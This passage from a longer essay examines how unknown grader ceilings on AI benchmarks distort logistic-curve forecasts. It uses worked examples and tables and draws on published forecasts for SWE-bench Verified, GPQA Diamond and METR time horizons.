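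As L falls towards the threshold, each halving of the gap between them delays the predicted date by about ln(2)/k. In the example this is roughly eight months, whether the gap shrinks from two points to one or from a tenth of a point to a twentieth. Reaching a gap of zero would take infinitely many halvings, so the date has no upper limit. If L is below the threshold, the formula contains the logarithm of a negative number and gives no date. Sandberg's broader definition of a sigmoid includes curves that reach their ceiling in a finite time, and on those curves a threshold exactly at L would have a date.

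A halving shifts the predicted date more when progress is slower. On the mathematics benchmark OTIS Mock AIME, where the fitted slope was about 3.1 a year, it would shift the date by less than three months. With a slope of 0.5 a year, the shift would be almost 17 months. A ceiling error that hardly matters on a fast-moving benchmark can therefore make the forecast for a slow one seriously wrong.

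### Raw scores and attainable shares

A forecaster who sets L at 100% when the grader ceiling is lower will predict too early a date for reaching a given raw score. If the true ceiling in the example is 95%, the predicted date for reaching 90% is about half a year too early. If the ceiling is 92%, the date is 1.3 years too early, and if it is 90% or less, the score will never reach 90%.

If the forecaster instead wants to know when AI will reach nearly the highest attainable score, overestimating the ceiling has the opposite effect and makes the predicted date too late. Suppose the target is 95% of the attainable score and the true ceiling is 60%. Relative to that ceiling, the two scores have log-odds of −0.69 and 0.69, so k is 1.39 and the midpoint is at half a year. The log-odds of 95% are 2.94, which the curve reaches 2.94/1.39 = 2.12 years after the midpoint. AI therefore reaches the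 target, a raw score of 57%, at about 2.6 years. A forecaster who believes the ceiling is 100% sets the target at a raw score of 95% and predicts 4.4 years, which is 1.8 years too late.

| True ceiling | Raw score of 90% (years) | 95% of the attainable score (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.7 | 4.4 |
| 95% | 4.2 | 4.3 |
| 92% | 5.0 | 4.1 |
| 90% | never | 4.1 |
| 80% | never | 3.7 |
| 60% | never | 2.6 |

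A forecaster who assumes a 100% ceiling predicts the dates in the top row, whatever the true ceiling is. Further down the table, the true date gets later for the raw score and earlier for the attainable share. If the true ceiling is 92%, the raw-score forecast is off by 1.3 years, but the attainable-share forecast is off by only about three months. The attainable-share forecast has a large error only if the benchmark is very faulty or scores have already begun to flatten.

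A forecaster who learns that the ceiling is 60% has to refit the curve with L at 60%, as well as lower the threshold from 95% to 57%. Lowering the threshold but keeping L at 100% gives a forecast of 1.7 years, which is almost a year too early.

Real forecasts have overshot in a way a ceiling could explain. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reviews a survey in which 421 people predicted the best benchmark scores at the end of 2025. For the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, their median prediction was 88% and the result was 80.9%. Some forecasters had argued that scores rise quickly once a benchmark reaches the steep part of the S-curve, and put the saturation point around 90%. The predictions were personal judgements, and few can have come from a fitted curve, but this argument uses the same reasoning as a logistic forecast.

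Epoch AI doubts that flawed tasks held the score at about 80%. It cites analyses that put the error rate between 5% and 10%, and notes that the many models it had run had together solved 87% of the tasks. OpenAI's audit weakens the first argument, since it found faults in at least 16.4% of the tasks. The second argument shows that at least one model can pass most tasks, but not that a single model could pass them all. If each model has a one in five chance of passing a faulty task, the chance that at least one of ten independent models passes it is 89%. Still, GPT-5.2 passed enough faulty tasks to put its own ceiling near 90% or higher, so part of the gap between 80.9% and a perfect score must come from models failing tasks they could have solved.

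### When the scores have begun to bend

The two scores in the example come from early in the climb. When later scores flatten under a grader ceiling and the forecaster still holds L at 100%, the fitted slope comes out too low. Suppose that the true ceiling is 60% and the records follow the true curve exactly for four years:

| Year | Record | Log-odds, ceiling at 60% | Log-odds, ceiling at 100% |
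|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | −0.69 | −1.39 |
| 1 | 40% | 0.69 | −0.41 |
| 2 | 53.3% | 2.08 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 58.2% | 3.47 | 0.33 |

The log-odds rise by 1.39 every year when calculated against the true ceiling. With a ceiling of 100%, they rise by 0.98, then 0.54, then 0.20, so progress appears to be fading. A least-squares line through the last column has a slope of only 0.57.

The predicted date for reaching 95% is year 4.4 based on two scores, year 5.6 based on three and year 7.3 based on four, so it gets later by more than a year with each year that passes. In year 3, the forecaster expects over four more years of progress, but the score can rise by only 1.8 more points. The record had passed 95% of the attainable score some months earlier.

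The bend is easier to miss when the ceiling is closer to 100%. If the ceiling is 92%, the records in years 0 to 4 are 20%, 40%, 62.6%, 78.7% and 86.7%. A line fitted with L at 100% has a slope of 0.82, compared with the true 1.02. It predicts a raw score of 90% at 4.2 years. This is closer to the true 5.0 than the original forecast of 3.7, because the low slope partly offsets the error from assuming too high a ceiling. The line predicts 95% of the attainable score at 5.1 years, when the true figure is 4.1. Both errors make this date later, so the forecast is nearly a year late, compared with three months late when it used only two scores.

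If the predicted date keeps moving later, that is therefore a reason to look for faulty items. It doesn't prove there are any, because a real slowdown in AI progress would affect the scores in the same way.

### Taking the grader's limit for a limit of AI

A forecaster can avoid the falling slope by estimating L from the data. With the four exact scores above, this fit would find the 60% ceiling and correctly predict that the raw score will never reach 90% and will reach 95% of the attainable maximum at 2.6 years. But someone who doesn't know about the faulty items may conclude that AI systems will never do more than 60% of the work that the benchmark represents.

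Suppose, for example, that 40% of the items are faulty and the grader rejects every good answer to them. The best model in year 3 scores 58.2% overall but gets 97% of the sound items right. Removing the faulty items would raise the top score from 58.2% to 97% without any new model. When Zhai and colleagues repaired questions in Humanity's Last Exam, scores on those questions similarly rose by a factor of two to six.

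Krakauer let the ceiling vary in his S-curve fits and estimated ceilings of 94% for MMLU, 92% for GPQA Diamond and 104% for HumanEval. The HumanEval estimate is impossible because scores can't exceed 100%. GPT-6 Astra's 96.3% on GPQA Diamond shows that neither the answer key nor AI ability limits scores to 92%.

The GPQA Diamond error fits a known tendency. Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting*, a review of forecasting methods, warn that fitted S-curves flatten "as early and as low" as the procedure allows, and that noisier data make this worse. If the true ceiling in the example were 100% and the fit chose 92%, the forecaster would predict a raw score of 90% in 5.0 years instead of the correct 3.7. So for raw scores, fixing L too high gives dates that are too early, while a free-ceiling fit on noisy scores is likely to give dates that are too late. Such a fit can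 even predict that the score will never be reached. Sandberg notes that early estimates of L tend to settle at about twice the current level, so a record of 40% would give a ceiling of 80% and no date for 90%.

Forecasters also fit S-curves to measures other than benchmark scores. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) applies them to the time horizon, the evaluation organisation METR's measure of how long a task AI systems can complete. The curves have one component for base models and another for reasoning models. The S-shaped version fitted the past data better than the two alternatives in the same model, and the paper concludes that future growth depends on whether there is another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning.

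The levelling-off may reflect a slowdown in AI, as this assumes, but it may also come from tasks that nobody can pass, because the horizon is calculated from graded tasks. The quality of the fit doesn't show which is the cause. METR's own *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) did not fit a logistic curve, on the grounds that the early part of one looks almost the same as an exponential, so a plateau is essentially impossible to predict without signs of levelling off.

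### Why middle thresholds are nearly immune

The ceiling matters much less to a forecaster who asks when the record will reach 50% or 60%. In the original example, with scores of 20% and 40%, the dates are as follows:

| Threshold | L = 100% (years) | L = 95% (years) | L = 90% (years) | Delay when L falls from 100% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.41 | 1.42 | 1.43 | 1 week |
| 60% | 1.83 | 1.85 | 1.89 | 3 weeks |
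| 70% | 2.28 | 2.34 | 2.43 | 8 weeks |
| 80% | 2.83 | 2.99 | 3.24 | 5 months |
| 85% | 3.18 | 3.45 | 3.97 | 9 months |
| 90% | 3.65 | 4.20 | never | no limit |

The ceiling has little effect on the predicted date for a score just above those already observed, partly because every curve has to pass through the observed scores. In the example, the curve goes through 40% in year 1 whatever the ceiling, so the predicted dates for 50% are close together. Beyond the last observed score, a lower ceiling always gives a later date, and the difference grows as the target score rises.

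The other reason is that when L falls by a small amount, ln(s/(L − s)) rises by that amount divided by L − s. A one-point fall from 100% therefore adds 0.02 to the logarithm for a threshold of 50%, 0.10 for 90% and 0.20 for 95%. With the changes in k and t0 included, lowering the ceiling from 100% to 99% delays the 50% date by less than a day and the 90% date by about four weeks. Later points cause longer delays, and going from 93% to 92% delays the 90% date by over four months.

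"Middle" here means the middle of the range that can be scored. If the ceiling is 60%, a threshold of 50% is five-sixths of the way to the ceiling. The true crossing then comes at 1.66 years, and a forecaster who assumes a 100% ceiling predicts it about three months too early. On a benchmark with a modest share of faulty items, such as 5% or 10%, a raw threshold between 50% and 70% is safe enough.

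The predicted date for a high threshold also depends more on the choice of formula. Sandberg plots curves that are identical up to the midpoint and share a ceiling, but approach that ceiling at very different speeds. Two forecasters who agreed on L but chose different S-curves like these would predict the same date for 50%, but could predict very different dates for 90%.

An AI company that wants to know when a benchmark will stop being useful gains little from the date when the record passes a middle threshold such as 50%. Once the record has passed that threshold, there is also nothing left to forecast.

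### An uncertain ceiling gives lopsided dates

Usually the forecaster knows only a range for the ceiling. Suppose that in the 20% and 40% example it could be anywhere between 88% and 100%, with every value equally likely. Each ceiling gives its own date for a raw score of 90%, and together they form a distribution:

| Chance that the record has reached 90% | By (years) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 3.7 |
| 25% | 3.9 |
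| 50% | 4.4 |
| 75% | 5.6 |
| 80% | 6.5 |
| 83% | all possible dates |

The distribution of dates is lopsided. The earliest date that any ceiling in the range gives is 3.65 years, only nine months before the median. There is no limit on how late the date can be, and there is about a 17% chance that the ceiling is below 90%, in which case the date never comes. The forecast therefore has no meaningful average date. The forecaster can give a median, but should also give the chance of "never".

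When the ceiling is high enough for the record to reach 90%, the predicted date can be very late, but this is unlikely. A date later than 5.6 years requires a ceiling within one point of the threshold, and a date later than 7.8 years requires one within a tenth of a point. The chance that the record reaches 90% after year 7.8 is less than 1%. If the record still hasn't reached 90% by then, the ceiling is probably below the threshold.

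The same uncertainty about L hardly affects the answers to the other questions. As L varies from 88% to 100%, the date for a raw score of 50% moves by nine days. The date for 95% of the attainable score always exists and ranges from 4.0 to 4.4 years.

Errors in the scores shift the date more evenly in both directions than errors in the ceiling do. If L is 100% and the second score should have been 38% or 42% instead of 40%, the 90% date becomes 4.0 or 3.4 years, about a third of a year later or earlier than the original. Such an error matters about as much as changing L by a few points when L is near 100%, and much less than such a change when L is close to the threshold.

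A range of a few points for the ceiling is realistic even with good data. *Forecasting Energy Needs with Logistics* (2024) fits a logistic curve to cumulative US production of conventional oil. The data cover 85% of the curve and fit it very well, yet the ceiling is still uncertain by ±2.8% at 95% confidence. The midpoint is known to within three months. The paper takes these uncertainties from look-up tables. Petropoulos and colleagues describe tables of this kind, built from 35,000 fits to simulated data with random noise added.

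Applying the ±2.8% error to the invented benchmark's central ceiling of 93% gives a range of 90.4% to 95.6%. The forecast reaches a raw score of 90% at 4.6 years with the central ceiling, 4.1 years with the highest and 6.5 years with the lowest. A symmetric error in the ceiling therefore moves the predicted date half a year earlier or almost two years later.

A fit with a fixed ceiling leaves out uncertainty about the ceiling. The 90% prediction interval in Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* covers the scatter of the scores around the curve and the standard errors of the fitted parameters. Epoch AI sets the ceiling, L, in advance instead of fitting it, so the interval would be equally wide whether the true ceiling were 100% or 91%.

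## Why the scores themselves rarely reveal the ceiling

A forecaster who doesn't know the grader ceiling could leave L free and estimate it from the scores. That works once the record has clearly levelled off, but forecasts are most useful well before then. While the record is still low, curves with very different ceilings fit the scores about equally well.

### Two curves that start alike

Take a benchmark with a record of 5% in year 0 and 10% in year 1. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 100% passes through both scores, and so does one with a ceiling of 60%:

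| Year | Ceiling at 100% | Ceiling at 60% | Gap (points) | Standard error on 198 questions (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 0 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 10.0% | 10.0% | 0 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 19.0% | 18.3% | 0.7 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 33.1% | 29.5% | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 51.1% | 40.8% | 10.3 | 3.6 |

The last column shows the standard error of a score on the 100% curve, for a test the size of GPQA Diamond. The two curves differ by only a quarter of a standard error in year 2, about one in year 3, and nearly three in year 4.

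Even this comparison understates the forecaster's difficulty, because it treats the first two scores as exact. A 60% curve with a slope of 1.03 a year and a midpoint at 2.65 years passes through 3.7%, 9.3%, 20.3%, 35.4% and 48.0%, each within one standard error of the 100% curve. So five yearly scores, the last of them above 50%, may not rule out a ceiling of 60%. In year 5 the 100% curve reaches 69%, and a score that high rules out a 60% ceiling without any curve fitting.

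A bigger test, with 2,500 questions, would reduce the standard error in year 4 to 1.0 point and make the gap between 51.1% and 48.0% easy to see. But real scores can differ from a fitted curve by much more than sampling error, as they did on OTIS Mock AIME.

The growth rate explains why the curves are so alike. As a proportion of its current level, the score grows at a rate of k(1 − y/L). At a score of 5%, the bracket is 0.95 if the ceiling is 100% and 0.92 if it is 60%, and a slightly larger k makes up the difference. Far below the ceiling, the logistic curve is almost an exponential:

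y ≈ L × exp(k(t − t0))

When scores are far below the ceiling L, halving L and moving the midpoint earlier by ln(2)/k, where k is the growth rate, leaves the logistic curve almost unchanged. Low scores can therefore show how fast the record is growing, but not whether it will level off soon at a low ceiling or later at a high one. John D. Cook's *Trying to fit a logistic curve* makes a similar point with a drawing.

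In principle, three exact scores are enough to fix a logistic curve, as Sandberg notes. If the first two are 5% and 10%, a score of y in year 2 implies a ceiling of

L = 1 / (20 − 100y)

| Score in year 2 | Implied ceiling |
|---|---|
| 17% | 33% |
| 18% | 50% |
| 19% | 100% |
| 20% | none: the score doubles every year |

On a 198-question test, raising the score from 17% to 20% takes six more right answers, which would change the forecast from a ceiling of a third to no ceiling.

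### The evidence behind the general warnings

Researchers in other fields have also run into this problem. Sandberg cites a July 2020 paper that used a logistic model to predict a worldwide total of 14.12 million COVID-19 infections. By September 2021, the number of cases was at least ten times as high.

Sandberg gives a mathematical argument that, for some S-curves, even perfectly precise early data contain no information about the ceiling. His example is a curve that grows exponentially until it reaches half its ceiling, then slows. Two such curves with ceilings of 50% and 100% can be identical up to a score of 25%, so no number of exact scores below that level could distinguish them. A forecaster can avoid this problem by assuming a logistic curve, whose growth slows a little from the start. But the estimate of the ceiling then depends on that assumption, and Sandberg calls the certainty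 it gives spurious.

Sandberg also ran a simulation in which the true curve was logistic with a ceiling of 1. Each run sampled five points, the last at about 27% of the ceiling, with noise of standard deviation 0.05. Over 500 runs, the estimated ceiling averaged 0.88 when the slope was unknown and 1.04 when it was known. These averages overstate the method's accuracy, because the procedure started by treating every ceiling between 0 and 2 as equally likely, which gives an average of 1 before any data are seen. He adds that the uncertainty in any single run, which is all a forecaster has, is far larger than the spread of the 500 estimates.

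Sandberg gives an argument, but no count of cases, for why early estimates tend to settle at about twice the current level. If all we know about the ceiling L is that it is higher than the current level y, then under a standard assumption about quantities of unknown scale, the chance that L exceeds some higher value x is y/x. L is then as likely to be above 2y as below it, which makes 2y the natural guess. In the examples Sandberg examined, the true ceiling was regularly much higher. He therefore recommends treating any estimate from before the midpoint as a lower bound.

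This advice has an exception when growth slows sharply while the level is still low. The estimate is then better treated as an upper bound. Sandberg also concedes in a footnote that an S-curve is near zero or near its ceiling most of the time, so halfway up is the least likely place to find it. On a benchmark, a record score of 30% may well produce a fitted ceiling near 60% even if every question is sound, so that ceiling is not evidence that 40% of the questions are faulty.

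Sandberg discusses a rule of thumb that forecasts become reliable once the data pass a third of the ceiling, but a forecaster must already know the ceiling to apply it.

The other general warning, that fitted curves flatten too early and too low, has a narrower basis. Theodore Modis wrote that passage in the review by Petropoulos and colleagues, and he had said almost the same thing thirteen years earlier in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (Modis, 2007). In the earlier paper he reports fitting between 15,000 and 20,000 S-curves to historical data over 22 years, but he doesn't say in either text how often the fitted ceilings were too low, or by how much. In both he cites a large simulation study that measured the size of the errors in the fitted parameters, but he doesn't offer it as evidence that the ceiling errors tend to go in one direction. Sandberg's average of 0.88 gives the warning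 some independent support.

According to Modis, if the data cover about half of the curve and each point is uncertain by ±10%, the fitted ceiling is uncertain by ±20% at 95% confidence. If the fitted ceiling is 80%, the true ceiling could then be anywhere from 64%, which would mean a badly broken benchmark, to 96%, which would mean a good one.

To offset the bias, Modis makes several fits that weight the data points differently and keeps the one with the highest ceiling, "within reason". Even so, his forecast for the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low ten years later. His method suits someone forecasting sales or oil production, but it is a poor way to look for a grader ceiling, because picking the highest of several estimates hides a ceiling that is actually low.

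### Ceilings estimated from AI scores

The ceilings that Krakauer estimated for three benchmarks rest on seven to ten records each. For every benchmark he kept the curve with the lowest AIC:

| Benchmark | Points | Chosen curve | Fitted ceiling | AIC of chosen curve | AIC of straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7 | Logistic | 94% | 25.9 | 27.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | 8 | Logistic | 92% | 16.7 | 29.6 |
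| HumanEval | 10 | Gompertz | 104% | 34.7 | 37.0 |

Each of Krakauer's S-curves has four adjustable parameters, and on MMLU there are only three more data points than parameters. He says the small sample makes statistical conclusions provisional.

AIC's penalty for extra parameters is too small when there are so few points. The usual correction is to add 2p(p + 1)/(n − p − 1), where p is the number of parameters and n the number of points. On MMLU this adds 20 to the logistic curve's AIC and only 3 to the straight line's, so the line has the lower, and therefore better, corrected AIC (30.0 against 45.9). With seven points, there is no good evidence that the MMLU scores bend at all, let alone that they are bending towards 94%. On GPQA Diamond the logistic curve still has the lower value (30.0 against 32.0), but the line's is lower if the noise level also counts as a parameter.

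GPQA Diamond is the most instructive of the three because its scores did seem to be flattening, yet GPT-6 Astra has since scored more than four points above the fitted ceiling.

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) analysed thousands of scores on six benchmarks from open-weight models, which anyone can download. They fitted a sigmoid with a free upper limit to the scores, against the logarithm of the computing power used for a model's initial training instead of against time. The curve marks the score that 98% of models with a given amount of compute should stay below. They fitted it to models from one period and then checked how many models from the next period stayed below it.

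On four of the six benchmarks, including GPQA and MMLU-Pro, the share of newer models scoring at or below the curve was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. On MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, too many newer models scored above the curve. The attainable score for a given amount of compute was still rising.

The stable results don't establish four ceilings, because Zhang and colleagues compared periods only over the range of compute that both covered. This tested the height of the curve within that range, not the upper limit beyond it. Apparent limits can also move a long way. In a separate estimate for models with 13 billion parameters, the attainable score rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end on MATH Level 5, and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. Larger models score above 52% on MMLU-Pro, so that figure reflects the limits of small models rather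 than the grader's ceiling.

Estimating the ceiling from the data is even riskier for a measure without a natural maximum, such as METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI systems complete half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found that this horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* fitted a single logistic curve to the horizons of 15 leading models, the latest from November 2025. It put the inflection point, where growth stops speeding up, at 6 June 2025. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, so the fit implied that the horizon would never exceed twice its mid-2025 level. The paper presented this as a plausible alternative to exponential growth and acknowledged that it had tested the curve only on the data used to fit it.

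The next model released did not follow the curve, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, which ranks the fit first in a list of wrongly predicted plateaus. The exact horizons of recent models are disputable. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that other reasonable fits lower them by up to 35%, and that excluding publicly available tasks lowers Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%. But if horizons double every seven months, a 40% cut delays the trend by only about five months.

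Astral Codex Ten recommends that people who know nothing about what drives a trend expect it to continue for about as long as it has already lasted. For AI progress since 2019, that would mean about seven more years. This rule applies the reasoning behind Sandberg's 2y to time instead of level, and it is just as rough.

### How a record flattens by itself

A running best score levels off even when there is no ceiling nearby. Suppose that AI progress has stopped completely and companies keep releasing models like the ten in the earlier example, each averaging 90% in the long run with an independent error of 2.1 points. The record then develops like this:

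| Models tested | Expected record | Expected number of records so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 1.0 |
| 2 | 91.2% | 1.5 |
| 5 | 92.4% | 2.3 |
| 10 | 93.2% | 2.9 |
| 20 | 93.9% | 3.6 |
| 50 | 94.7% | 4.5 |
| 100 | 95.3% | 5.2 |

Suppose every model has a true ability of 90% and their scores differ only by independent random errors. The first ten models raise the record by 3.2 points and the next ten by 0.7. The nth model has a 1 in n chance of beating all the earlier ones, so new records become rarer, and the record plotted against time looks like the upper half of an S-curve. A logistic fit with a free ceiling would probably put the ceiling in the mid-90s, which is neither the models' ability nor the grader's ceiling, which might be 100%. In practice the effect is weaker, because models share some of their errors.

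Luck can also hide real progress. If a model that would average 90% happens to score 94%, later models that would average 91%, 92% and 93% usually won't beat that score, so the record stays flat until the models catch up.

The way the forecaster stores the series can hide a stall in scores. If a table lists only new records, a year without one adds no rows, so the fit has no information about the stall. Carrying the old record forward to every later date makes the stall visible, but it counts one measurement many times.

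Zhang and colleagues used a 98% level instead of the maximum because outliers were common in their data. Unlike the maximum, that level doesn't keep rising just because more models take the test. Estimating it requires many scores, so a forecaster with eight record points can't use this method.

### Three explanations for a plateau

A forecaster has to establish that a plateau exists before explaining it. METR measured how often the maintainers of open-source projects would accept code written by successive AI models, and suggested that the rate was rising slowly. The blog Entropic Thoughts tested this by leaving out one data point at a time and predicting it from the others. A rising line had an error of 0.0129, a single step up had 0.0117, and a constant rate had 0.0100. The constant rate did best, but this is weak evidence of a plateau, because a simple model often predicts a few noisy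 points better than a more complicated one, even when the complicated one is closer to the truth.

If the scores really have levelled off, the main explanations are that some items are faulty, so good answers to them earn nothing, that some are sound but far harder than the rest, or that AI progress has slowed. A benchmark with wrong keys for 10% of its items and one with 10% extremely hard items can produce the same scores for years, levelling off near 90%. On the second benchmark, the record will start to climb again when a model can answer some of the hard items.

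An online discussion of SWE-bench Verified shows how hard it is to choose between these explanations. To estimate the share of tasks that no model could pass, one participant fitted logistic and bell-curve-based S-curves with free ceilings to the scores in four rankings. All the curves flattened below 80%, which implied that more than 20% of the tasks were impossible to pass. He thought this was clearly too high and concluded that slowing progress had probably pulled the fitted ceilings down.

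OpenAI's later audit found that 16.4% of tasks were faulty, which makes the faulty-task explanation more plausible than he thought. The fitted ceilings were still too low, because the record of 80.9% was already above all of them. Faults can explain only part of the shortfall, and the curves can't show whether the other failed tasks were unusually hard or progress had slowed.

The same participant suggested a way to detect a slowdown. The times people need for SWE-bench Verified tasks appear to follow a lognormal distribution, so their logarithms form a bell curve. If AI systems advance along that logarithmic scale at a steady pace, their scores should follow a symmetrical S-curve over time. A forecaster could fit the curve to the early scores and check whether later ones fall below it.

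He expected the signal from one benchmark to be weak. Faulty tasks also hold back the later scores, so a score that arrives later than forecast could reflect either a grader ceiling or a general slowdown. Comparing several benchmarks helps distinguish the two explanations. A general slowdown should appear on all of them at about the same date, including those where the record is still at 30% or 40%. A grader ceiling affects only its own benchmark and takes effect at a particular score, whatever the date. Ho and colleagues found, from many benchmarks together, that capabilities had grown faster since April 2024, which is a reason to doubt that a plateau on a single benchmark soon after that date reflects a general slowdown.

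To tell faulty items from hard ones, experts have to inspect the items that every leading model fails. An item is faulty if the experts find that the models agree on an answer and the key is wrong, and merely hard if experts can solve it and the grader accepts their solution. Later models provide a slower test. They should begin to solve the hard items, while the faulty ones will mostly stay unsolved unless a model has seen the key or guesses which answer the grader will accept.

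Researchers can also measure a ceiling directly by giving the grader answers already known to be good. In METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), project maintainers reviewed code changes without knowing their origin, and accepted only 68% of the human-written ones that the projects had adopted. That figure is a ceiling for the maintainers' reviews, not for the benchmark's automatic tests, but METR got it from one round of reviews without waiting for AI scores to level off.

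## Forecasts that set the ceiling at a perfect score

When forecasters can't estimate the ceiling from the scores, they have to assume one, and they usually assume a perfect score. Two sets of forecasts from 2025 used that ceiling. Models have since reached several of the predicted scores, so we can check the predicted dates and ask how much of each error came from the assumed ceiling.

### How Epoch AI made its forecasts

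In September 2025, Epoch AI published *AI in 2030*, a report commissioned by Google DeepMind. The report's forecasts concern scientific research, so Epoch AI picked benchmarks that resemble work in a particular field, such as SWE-bench Verified for software engineering. It took the scores from leaderboards and from companies' announcements of new models. Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?* notes that some of those companies kept their testing methods private. The mathematics charts cover only general-purpose language models, not specialised systems such as AlphaProof.

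Deciding which models were plausibly the best when they came out takes some judgement, for example when a company publishes a high score long before it releases the model.

Epoch AI also rescaled the scores to allow for guessing. If r is the score from guessing, a raw score y becomes

(y − r) / (1 − r)

Rescaling scores to correct for guessing also lowers the grader ceiling. On a four-option test, a raw ceiling of 92% becomes 89.3%. A rescaled score of 90% corresponds to a raw score of 92.5%, so a forecast of when models will reach it sets a target above the ceiling, even though a raw score of 90% is attainable. Guessing scores close to zero on SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath, so rescaling has little effect there.

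Epoch AI fitted the sigmoid against time alone, without separate terms for compute or data quality. It cites David Owen's *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?* (2024) as a precedent, which related scores to training compute. According to the summary by Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), Owen could predict average performance over many tasks but not performance on single tasks.

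The 90% prediction interval assumes normally distributed errors, so a score is as likely to land a given distance above the curve as the same distance below it. This can't be right near the top of the scale, because a curve at 97% has only three points of room above it.

For software and mathematics, Epoch AI drew these conclusions:

| Benchmark | What a model has to do | Position in September 2025 | Forecast |
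|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix reported problems in open-source software | Best score about 70% | Solved in 2026 |
| AIME | Solve competition problems with integer answers | Largely solved | None needed |
| USAMO | Write proofs for the US Mathematical Olympiad | Sharp recent progress | May soon follow AIME |
| FrontierMath | Solve problems of up to expert level, with answers that a program can check | Rapid progress | Solved as early as 2027 |

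Epoch AI doesn't define "solved" as a particular score in its account of its method. This makes the forecasts harder to check. It also makes it harder to see where the ceiling matters most, because the same grader fault can shift the forecast dates for 80% and 95% by very different amounts.

### Testing the label-noise argument

Epoch AI's argument for ignoring wrong labels is that most of its data points lie below any ceiling they impose. We can test it with a rough version of the SWE-bench Verified fit, using three scores that were known when Epoch AI published. Claude 3 Opus scored 22.0% in Anthropic's own tests, according to Keenable's *In fifteen months, Claude went from fixing one in five GitHub issues*. The fit places this score at 29 February 2024, the date in the model's version label. Anthropic released the model four days later, a difference that moves the dates below by less than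 a week. The other two scores come from a forum post by tdko, in *tdko's Shortform*, who puts the best score at about 64% in early April 2025 and 75% in August, when OpenAI released GPT-5. A least-squares line through the log-odds of these scores gives the following dates:

| Ceiling L | Slope (per year) | Date for 80% | Date for 90% | Date for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.65 | Early October 2025 | Early April 2026 | Mid-September 2026 |
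| 95% | 1.75 | Late October 2025 | End of June 2026 | Never |
| 92% | 1.83 | Early November 2025 | Mid-November 2026 | Never |
| 83.6% | 2.17 | Late January 2026 | Never | Never |

The last row uses the ceiling that would follow from OpenAI's audit if the 82 tasks it found faulty could never be passed.

Epoch AI's argument works for small corrections and moderate scores. Lowering the ceiling from 100% to 92% raises the slope by 11% and delays the forecast date for reaching 80% by less than a month. But it delays the date for reaching 90% by more than seven months, and the forecast never reaches 95%, which is above the new ceiling.

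The argument also leaves out the distance between each score and the ceiling, which affects the slope. All three scores lie below 83.6%, but lowering the ceiling from 100% to that value still raises the slope by almost a third. The 75% score is then less than nine points from the ceiling, which puts it close to saturation on the fitted curve.

A forecast that gives only a year can still stay the same despite a fair amount of label noise. If "solved" means a raw score of 90%, the date stays in 2026 with a ceiling of 92% but moves to March 2027 with a ceiling of 91%. If it means 95% of the attainable score, a ceiling of 92% moves the date from September to late May 2026.

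A fit to three scores is crude, and its forecast depends on more than the ceiling. Replacing the final score of 75% with 70%, the rounder figure that Epoch AI gives for the best score, delays the date the forecast reaches 90% by two months, almost as much as lowering the ceiling to 95% does.

### Predicting ability first and the score second

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale and colleagues predicted how well AI agents would do on long practical tasks. They made their forecasts in February 2025, half a year before Epoch AI made its own. An agent here is a language model inside a scaffold, a program that lets the model run commands and edit files.

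They compared six methods. Two use a sigmoid to predict a benchmark score directly from either the model's release date or its training compute. The other four first predict a general measure of ability from the date or the compute, and then predict the score from that measure.

One measure of ability is the model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and pick the better one. The other, PC-1, is a weighted combination of scores on several benchmarks, with weights chosen to capture as much of the variation between models as possible. With Elo, the two steps are

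Elo = c × t + d

score = σ(e × Elo + f)

where t is the release date, σ is the logistic function with an upper limit of 1, and c, d, e and f are constants estimated from the data. Putting the first line into the second gives a logistic curve in time with a slope of e × c. This is the same kind of curve that Epoch AI fitted, but Pimpale and colleagues get the slope from more data. Only the best models go into the first step, while every model with a score and a rating can go into the second.

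They set the upper limit to 1 for every benchmark except RE-Bench, where scores can exceed 1.

To choose between the methods, Pimpale and colleagues ran a backtest, in which a forecaster fits a method to older results and checks it against newer ones. They took 38 models from a public leaderboard with six benchmarks, including GPQA and MMLU-Pro, and sorted them by release date into four groups. They fitted each method to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on. The errors below are root-mean-square errors for the best models, in percentage points:

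| Route to the score | From training compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The direct route from release date is closest to Epoch AI's method, and its typical error was about 50% larger than the best route's. Pimpale and colleagues used Elo for their actual forecasts because ratings were available for almost all leading models.

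The backtest provides little evidence about the ceiling. Among the models tested, the top scores were about 87% on IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions, and 73% on the reasoning benchmark BBH. On the other four benchmarks, no model scored above 56%. At those scores, curves with ceilings of 90% and 100% give much the same predictions, especially since some test periods lasted only two months.

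Pimpale and colleagues made two forecasts each for SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, a set of computer security challenges. One forecast was for their own simple scaffold and the other was for the best published scaffolds. The choice of scaffold made a big difference on SWE-bench Verified, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% with the simple scaffold and 62.2% with the best public one.

| Benchmark and scaffold | Forecast for January 2026 | Forecast date for 90% |
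|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, simple | 54% | January 2028 |
| SWE-bench Verified, best | 87% | March 2026 |
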